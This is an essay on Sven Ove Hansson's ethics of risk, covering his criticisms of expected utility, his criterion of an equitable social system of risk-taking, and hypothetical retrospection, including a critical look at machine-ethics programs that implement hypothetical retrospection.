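Hansson has a related objection to adding up different people's harms and benefits. He imagines a polluting industry in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total health risk. The people who live next to the plant bear all of that risk and get only a small share of the benefits. The plant would pass a standard risk-benefit analysis because the total doesn't depend on who gains and who loses.

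This is an old dispute. Smart asked why, if it is rational for someone to accept the pain of a dentist visit to prevent a toothache, it is not also rational to choose a similar pain for Jones to prevent a pain equal to the toothache for Robinson. As Eggleston recounts, the philosopher John Rawls replied in 1971 that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

Rawls's objection is serious, but it has little to do with risk. We could make the same complaint if the plant were certain to make ten neighbours ill. Expected utility also does not require anyone to add up benefits and harms as the risk-benefit analyst does. Someone who thinks the same total harm is worse when it falls on a few people can give that outcome a lower utility before multiplying by its probability.

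### Between two disciplines

In 2010 Hansson wrote that decision theory had mostly been good for ethics but had also caused two problems. One was that moral philosophers had ignored questions about taking risks and imposing them on others, because they believed these belonged to decision theory. Decision theorists did not deal with the ethical side of these questions either.

Hansson is right about the decision theorists. Eggleston says that fairness, justice and individual rights are largely absent from their field, except in some work on how groups should choose. But some moral philosophers did discuss risk, so it is an exaggeration to say that they left it alone. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a chance of harm can violate somebody's rights, and Judith Jarvis Thomson published an essay called "Imposing Risk" in 1985. Hansson cites both. In his encyclopedia entry he makes the more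 defensible claim that moral philosophers had not treated risk systematically until recently.

In 2010 Hansson recommended that moral philosophers intrude "unabashedly" on the territory of decision theory. In *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, Wedgwood (2023) sees the same gap, complaining that hardly anyone has studied how to combine decision theory with ethical theories that do not judge acts only by their consequences. Unlike Hansson, however, he thinks that some kind of expected value is the only plausible guide to action under uncertainty that theorists have found in three centuries, and he wants moral philosophers to use it more.

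### Harm that several acts cause together

In the 2010 paper, Hansson also criticized moral philosophers for adopting from decision theory the idea that we must judge an act by the consequences that we can assign to that act alone.

Decision theory encourages this. Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table, with a row for each thing the person could do and a column for each state of the world. Other people's actions are part of the state of the world, just like the weather. The person compares her rows and takes everything else as given.

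Judging each act only by its consequences, given what other people do, could be a mistake. In an invented case, three factories stand on a river, and each can release one unit of a chemical. One unit in the water is harmless, but two or more make a hundred people ill. All three factories release the chemical, and a hundred people fall ill. Each manager can truthfully say that stopping would have made no difference, because the other two units would have been enough to cause the illness. Judged this way, none of the managers did any harm.

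Hansson would say that the combined effect is a valid argument against releasing the chemical, even though we cannot isolate any one manager's contribution. He would also accept such arguments about several acts by the same person. In a note to the 2004 paper, he had set this problem aside as separate from that of uncertain outcomes, and nothing has to be uncertain in the case of the three factories.

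Uncertainty actually makes the case easier for someone who calculates expected harm. Suppose a manager thinks that each of the other factories will release its unit with probability p, independently of the other. His own unit makes the difference only if exactly one of them does, and the probability of that is

2 × p × (1 − p).

If p is 0.9, this comes to 0.18, and he should expect his unit to make 18 people ill. That may be reason enough to stop. But if p is 0.99, the expected number falls to about two, and if he is certain that the others will pollute, it is zero. His reason to stop therefore weakens as he becomes more certain that the others will pollute. This strange result supports Hansson.

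The philosopher Derek Parfit had noticed the problem before Hansson. In 1984 he listed it among the mistakes that people make in "moral mathematics", and he held that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong. Philosophers were still arguing about what he meant twenty years later, as in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004). It is also doubtful that decision theory is to blame, since utilitarians were judging single acts by their effects long before anyone drew up decision tables. Hansson nevertheless kept to his diagnosis in *Back to Basics*, a chapter of his 2013 book on the ethics of risk. He argues there that moral philosophers have relied on an outdated, "pre-Newtonian" view of causality, which they largely imported from decision theory, where he says it may be a more useful simplification.

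The case of the factories is a problem for people who apply the expected value formula to each act separately, but the formula can also be applied to whole moral codes. The philosopher Brad Hooker compares codes by the expected value of everyone's accepting them. If everyone accepted a code that let factories release the chemical, a hundred people would fall ill. A code that forbade the release would prevent this, so Hooker can use expected value to condemn all three managers.

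### Putting morality into the outcomes

A defender of expected utility can answer many of Hansson's examples by describing the outcomes more fully. "A man dies because somebody aimed a brick at him" can have a lower utility than "a man dies because somebody did not look". The utilities can also depend on who is choosing. According to Wedgwood, some consequentialists hold that it is worse, from my point of view, if I kill someone and you fail to stop me than if you kill someone and I fail to stop you. The manager at the chemical factory could likewise assign an especially low utility to the outcome in which she has sent a man to his death.

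In the encyclopedia entry, Hansson admits that outcomes can in principle include violated rights and people's intentions. But he says this still leaves out the moral significance of taking a risk, because that is not a property of any possible outcome.

A variation on the gas leak example shows what he might mean. There are two equally skilled repairmen, Anders and Bo, and one of them has to go in. The manager can send Anders because she dislikes him, or she can toss a coin. If sending either man is equally bad, the coin toss has the same expected utility as sending Anders. But the coin toss is plainly fairer, because both men have an equal chance of being sent before the coin lands.

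A defender of expected utility can also count how Anders was chosen as part of the outcome. "Anders goes in after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Anders goes in because the manager dislikes him", and it can have a higher utility. Nothing seems to prevent this, so Hansson's answer is too quick if he means that the formula cannot cover such cases.

Hansson's critique is much stronger as an objection to the division of labour in which moral philosophers judge outcomes without thinking about risk and decision theorists derive the value of risky options from those judgments. Somebody has to decide how much a fair toss is worth before the calculation starts. That is already a moral judgment about how to expose people to danger, so the values that go into the calculation can no longer be settled without thinking about risk.

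The fuller descriptions also create a problem for von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof, which requires a person to compare each outcome with a wide range of gambles. For example, one outcome might be "the brick lands on an empty pavement after a 10% chance of a death". Nobody can choose to have this for certain, because then there would have been no 10% chance, so it is unclear what preferring this outcome to a gamble would mean.

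Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, argue that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of moral theories other than consequentialism, but that other versions are harder to fit in. They conclude that decision theory is not exclusively consequentialist, but not necessarily neutral between moral theories either.

A case that Wedgwood takes from the philosopher Seth Lazar shows how an obvious attempt can fail. Alice can save herself from a lethal attack only by killing Bill and using his body as a shield. She is almost certain that Bill ordered the attack, and if he did, killing him does not violate his rights. Suppose we measure how wrong each act would be, multiply by the probabilities, and tell Alice to minimize the result. If there is a 1% chance that Bill is innocent, and killing an innocent man counts as 100 units of wrongness,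 then killing him has an expected wrongness of

0.01 × 100 = 1.

Letting herself die has an expected wrongness of zero, so she has to let herself die. The same would be true for any chance of error above zero, so nobody could ever defend themselves in real life.

Wedgwood thinks the solution is to weigh the values of the acts themselves, which need not all come from their consequences. Lazar published a decision theory based on duties in 2017, but Wedgwood thinks it has grave problems. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith had argued in 2006 that such difficulties are a serious problem for non-consequentialist theories, according to *What Would Lewis Do?*, while Colyvan and his colleagues are more optimistic. Unlike Jackson and Smith, Hansson would take a moral theory's failure to fit the formula as a reason to doubt the formula.

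Colyvan, Cox and Steele also worry that a model may lose or distort people's reasons for acting, even when it gives the right answer. A manager might refuse to send in the repairman simply because she thinks she has no right to. A decision theorist can represent her choice by assigning a very low utility to his death, but the manager may never have weighed his death against anything.

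## Hansson's alternatives and their use, 2003 to 2026

Hansson's own rule for imposing risks starts from the view that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by other people, meaning a right that a strong enough reason can override. Such reasons must exist, because anyone who drives a car in your town slightly raises your chance of dying. Hansson calls the question of when we may override this right the exemption problem.

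One answer is to ignore every risk below some limit, say a one in a million chance of death. Nozick had already seen the problem with this. People who believe in rights usually think that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Since they recognize no lower limit for harms, it is hard to see on what basis they could set one for probabilities. Hansson grants that a slight chance of a serious harm differs from a slight harm, but he finds no basis in theories of rights for deciding where to put the limit.

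Requiring everyone's consent does not work either. If everyone had a veto, neighbours could stop each other from driving or heating their houses with coal. Some theorists ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hansson compares two versions of this idea. John Harsanyi let people know the odds, so if a fifth of the population will be migrant workers, each person has a 20% chance of becoming one. He concluded that they would choose the society with the highest expected utility. Rawls gave them no odds and concluded that they would choose the society whose worst position is as good as possible. The result therefore depends on how people deal with uncertainty, which is the question the approach was meant to answer.

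### A fair system of risks

In the 2004 paper, Hansson considers five rules. The simplest is that we may expose somebody to a risk if the benefits outweigh it. This would let a factory endanger its neighbours for the profit of shareholders who live elsewhere, so he next requires the benefit to go to the person at risk. That rule would stop the factory, but it would also stop nearly every other activity that puts people at risk, including driving, because a pedestrian in Stockholm gains nothing from a particular stranger's permission to drive there.

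The solution is to consider everyone's driving together. Strangers may put you at risk with their cars if you may do the same to them, and if you are better off with this arrangement than without it. But this rule only lets people exchange risks of the same kind. Suppose a factory near your home emits a slightly harmful chemical while making a product you never use. A distant factory emits a different harmful chemical while making something you do use, and one of its neighbours uses the product made near you. Each of you bears a risk for the other's benefit. Hansson therefore allows any risk that is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For instance, a man who never drives may have to accept the risks of traffic, but in return he may use a wood stove that pollutes more than other people's.

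This would still permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the other class lives in safety and comfort. Everyone benefits from that system, but it is plainly unjust. Hansson's final rule is that we may expose someone to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that also benefits her. He proposed this criterion in 2003 and still called it preliminary in 2004. The 2022 revision of his encyclopedia entry adds that such a system can be required to remove or compensate for social inequalities caused by disease and disability.

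Risk analysts usually accept a risk if the total benefits exceed the total risks, measured as expected values. An invented example shows the difference. A plant gives 1,000 people a benefit worth 10 each, but ten of them live next door and bear a health risk that is as bad for each of them as losing 100. The total is

1,000 × 10 − 10 × 100 = 9,000,

so the risk analyst approves the plant. Each neighbour, however, ends up with 10 − 100 = −90, so Hansson's rule forbids it. If the other 990 people pay each neighbour 100, the neighbours end up with 10 each and everyone else with about 9. The total is still 9,000, so the risk analyst's rule gives no reason to make the payment. Hansson's rule does. In his terms, it is not enough to show that the risk is worth taking. One has to show that it is acceptable for Ms. Smith, in particular, to be exposed to it.

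Under Hansson's rule, people can't cancel one person's loss with another person's gain. But somebody still has to weigh Ms. Smith's risks against her own benefits, and the rule includes no method for doing so. If the probabilities are known, she could use expected utility. If nobody knows what a new pesticide does to people, the kind of uncertainty Hansson compares to a jungle, nobody can tell whether it works to her advantage.

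It is also unclear whose judgment of her advantage counts. In *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007), Hansson discusses a negligence-law test of whether an average, reasonable person would take a precaution if she bore all the costs and benefits herself. He thinks this test is too lax, because some people are more cautious than average and we should not override their preferences without good reason. But suppose an unusually cautious pedestrian thinks the risks of the whole traffic system outweigh its benefits for her. Either her opinion settles the matter, which gives her the veto Hansson wanted to avoid, or other people decide for her which risks are worth taking.

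### Looking back from the future

Hansson returned to the criterion in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), which has one part on making prudent decisions about risk and another on resolving conflicts over it. His main proposal for making decisions is hypothetical retrospection, which he had set out in the 2007 paper.

Hansson begins with what people say after accidents. Companies admit that they should have done more, or they blame someone else. They hardly ever say that their safety budget had maximized total utility and that an occasional explosion was part of the calculation. Accident investigators ask how to prevent the next accident, not whether an expected utility calculation could justify the last one. He concludes that maximizing expected utility is not a stable strategy, because it looks much less satisfactory once a serious accident has happened.

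This is weak evidence that the original decisions were wrong. A company that calls deaths acceptable invites lawsuits, and investigators' job is to prevent accidents. If a calculation was correct beforehand, one accident does not make it incorrect. But Hansson makes only the practical claim that people do not stand by such decisions afterwards, and he wants a method that leads to decisions they can stand by.

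The method extends a familiar kind of advice, such as not to drink too much tonight because you will regret it tomorrow. When the future is uncertain, Hansson calls each possible future a branch. You imagine yourself at some point along a branch, look back at your decision and ask whether it was morally acceptable. If any options are acceptable from every branch, you should choose one of them, even if it is not the best option from any branch.

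In hypothetical retrospection, you judge a decision only by what you knew when you made it. This is a different and better rule than avoiding regret. Suppose you decline to put your savings into a risky company, and half a year later it has made all its shareholders rich. You may regret declining, but you can still think you were right, given what you knew. You also use the moral values you have at the time of the decision, even if you expect them to change. Someone who expects to become more callous with age cannot use that expectation to excuse a callous decision today.

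You can defend your decision by pointing to the branches that did not come about, since you did not know which one would. Hansson imagines a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If there is never a fire, the owner can say that there might have been one. If there is a fire, he may wish he had bought sprinklers, which are far better and far more expensive. But he can say that a fire was unlikely and that sprinklers would have left no money for other investments.

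Because nobody can examine every branch, Hansson advises taking each option in turn and looking for the branch in which it would be hardest to defend. You seldom need to look very far ahead, because the effects of different choices become harder to tell apart the further ahead you look. But you need to look far enough to compare the options fairly. Suppose you can have either €10,000 in a month or a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of €30,000 in a year. After a month, you wouldn't yet know whether the ticket had won, so you need to imagine looking back after a year.

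### When every option is hard to defend

As Hansson tells the story, the alarm is acceptable whether or not there is a fire. With higher stakes, there may be no option that is acceptable in every branch. Hansson then uses a function f(a,v) to represent how badly an option a violates moral requirements from a viewpoint v, which is a particular time in a particular branch. The value is zero if nothing is wrong with the option from that viewpoint. His rule is to choose the option whose highest value across all viewpoints is lowest.

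Suppose the building is full of workers and flammable solvents, and the owner also needs money to repair some dangerous machines. He might judge his options like this, on an invented scale from 0 to 10:

| Option | If there is no fire | If there is a fire | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Alarm | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sprinklers | 5 | 0 | 5 |

No protection gets a 4 even without a fire, because the owner knowingly left people in danger. Sprinklers get a 5 because he could not repair the machines. Every option has something wrong with it in at least one branch, but the alarm is never worse than 3, so he should choose it. The rule depends only on the order of the numbers. If he squared them, he should still choose the alarm, whereas squaring utilities can change which option has the highest expected utility.

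The table contains no probabilities, but Hansson says that the owner should take them into account in each value of f. If the chance of a fire is 1 in 20, having no protection is very hard to defend. If it is 1 in 100,000, the owner might lower the 9 to a 2 and the 4 to a 0. He might also raise the 1 for the alarm to a 3, because he spent money on it that he needed for the machines. He should then choose no protection. Hansson's rule differs in this way from the usual maximin rule, which is to make the worst outcome as good as possible however unlikely it is.

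But how much should a lower probability reduce f? Hansson does not say. The owner has to weigh the chance of a fire, the workers' lives, their rights and the cost, and somehow arrive at one judgment. A believer in expected utility could even define f as the amount by which an option falls short of the best one:

f(a,v) = EU(best option) − EU(a).

This is the same from every viewpoint and lowest for the option with the highest expected utility. Hansson's rule would then always choose the same options as expected utility theory, so it does not exclude the theory he is criticizing. It also makes the weighing harder to check, since a risk analyst at least has to write down her probabilities and values.

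A more basic problem with f is that it is hard to see why the table's two columns should differ. The owner must judge his decision by what he knew and valued when he made it, and that is the same whether or not a fire later breaks out.

Hansson considers a similar objection, that we might as well think about the options directly. He replies that imagining hindsight makes moral thinking more serious and concrete, and can change its result. This seems right. An owner who imagines explaining himself to an injured worker may realize that he never checked whether the fire exits were locked. But his failure to check was already a reason against his plan, even if no fire ever happens. Hypothetical retrospection is a good way to find such reasons, but the owner still has to decide how much they matter.

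Hansson presents the method as a framework for argument, not a complete moral theory. He compares it to the part of Rawls's theory that describes how people should reason about justice, as opposed to the principles Rawls thought they would choose. His short version for risk managers is to make a decision they can defend even if an accident happens. He also hoped the method might help people agree, because after an accident they argue mostly about who should have acted and less about what should have been done. But in 2007 he had no data on whether it did.

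### The place of probabilities

Hansson keeps a place for expected utility in this framework. He says it is often an important guide when it can be meaningfully calculated, especially if the aim is to maximize some total. If an official who wants to reduce traffic deaths leaves seat belts optional, and about 100 more people die each year as a result, she will find her decision hard to defend in retrospect. Even when nobody can put a number on a probability, Hansson thinks the case for a precaution is stronger if the branch in which it would help is likely.

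He also thinks that uncertainty gives people more moral freedom. A man buying his wife a theatre ticket should choose the play he knows she prefers, but if he has little idea which one that is, he may choose the play he would rather see himself. Hansson says the same about a doctor who can prescribe two drugs that differ only in their chances of a cure, 70% for one and 80% for the other. She should probably prescribe the better drug if these figures are well founded, but she has more freedom to choose if they are uncertain.

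The doctor's case is less convincing than the husband's, because the husband has his own reason to prefer one play, while the doctor has no reason to prefer the drug that seems worse. Baron would tell her that 80% is still the best guess. Clinical trials are a better example for Hansson, because doctors who are unsure which treatment is better can learn from assigning patients at random.

Hansson has continued to work on how to represent uncertainty. *Introduction* (Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi 2022), which opens a journal issue on severe uncertainty, describes a paper in which he distinguishes eight major types. Many can be quantified, but no single model seems to describe them all. *Introduction* also lists hypothetical retrospection, with scenario planning and others, among the main methods for decisions where probabilities are hard to obtain.

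### Hypothetical retrospection by machine

Computer scientists have tried to turn hypothetical retrospection into a procedure for machines. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, illustrate the idea with an example from Hansson. You can take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If you toss the coin and lose, you can still defend your choice because you had a good chance of something far better than an apple, whereas if you take the apple, you have no good defence for passing up that chance.

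Their program takes a list of actions and possible outcomes, with probabilities. For each outcome, it constructs an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. An outcome of another action defeats this argument if that outcome respects a moral principle that the first outcome violates, and if the first action was more likely than the other to violate that principle. The program chooses an action whose arguments all survive. If there isn't one, it adds up the probabilities of each action's outcomes whose arguments survive and chooses the action with the highest total.

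They tested the program on an imaginary university library. A student starts revising the night before a test, and the library's computer notices that all the other students have borrowed the same book. Should it recommend the book to him, although this means using their data? If it does, there is a 60% chance that he will use the book. He has a 70% chance of passing with the book and a 30% chance without it, so a recommendation gives him a chance of

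0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

There is also a 5% chance that the other students will find out. The program recommended the book when only passing mattered, and also when the others' finding out was as bad as passing was good, since 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49 is more than 0.30. It did not recommend it when finding out was five times as bad, since 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29 is less than 0.30, or when finding out was immeasurably worse than failing.

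In the last test, Kolker and colleagues combined the value of passing with a rule against misusing data. Recommending the book always broke the rule, so no argument for recommending it survived. Keeping quiet was open to criticism only if the student failed, which had a probability of 0.7. Keeping quiet therefore scored 0.3 and recommending the book scored 0, so the program kept quiet.

The tests that used a single scale of utility provide little evidence on whether hypothetical retrospection improves on expected utility, because in these tests the program always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. An outcome can defeat another only if its action has at least as high an expected utility, so no action with a lower expected utility can defeat the one with the highest. Every other action has some outcome that is worse than the best outcome of that action, so it always loses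 at least one argument.

The program also departs from Hansson's rule when no action is fully acceptable. Suppose one action is fine in 99% of cases and appalling in 1%, while another is fine in 90% and slightly wrong in 10%. The program selects the first action, whereas Hansson's rule favours the second unless the appalling outcome's low probability makes it much easier to defend.

Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extended the procedure to sequences of actions. Their test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. He can wait for a delivery, which may come too late, or steal insulin from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. When the program gave Hal's and Carla's interests equal priority, it had him steal the insulin, even after the researchers added a rule against stealing with the same priority. When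 Carla's interests came first, it chose a plan that put her at no risk. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of moral theories to the system's owners, regulators or the people it affects, so in a case like this those people make the hardest moral decision before the program starts.

The program also assesses each course of events only from its end, as its designers acknowledge, while Hansson wants retrospective assessments from points along the way too. Just after Hal has taken the insulin, nobody knows whether Carla will need it, but she already has reason to complain. If she turns out not to need it and he later replaces it, someone judging only from the end could easily overlook what he did to her.
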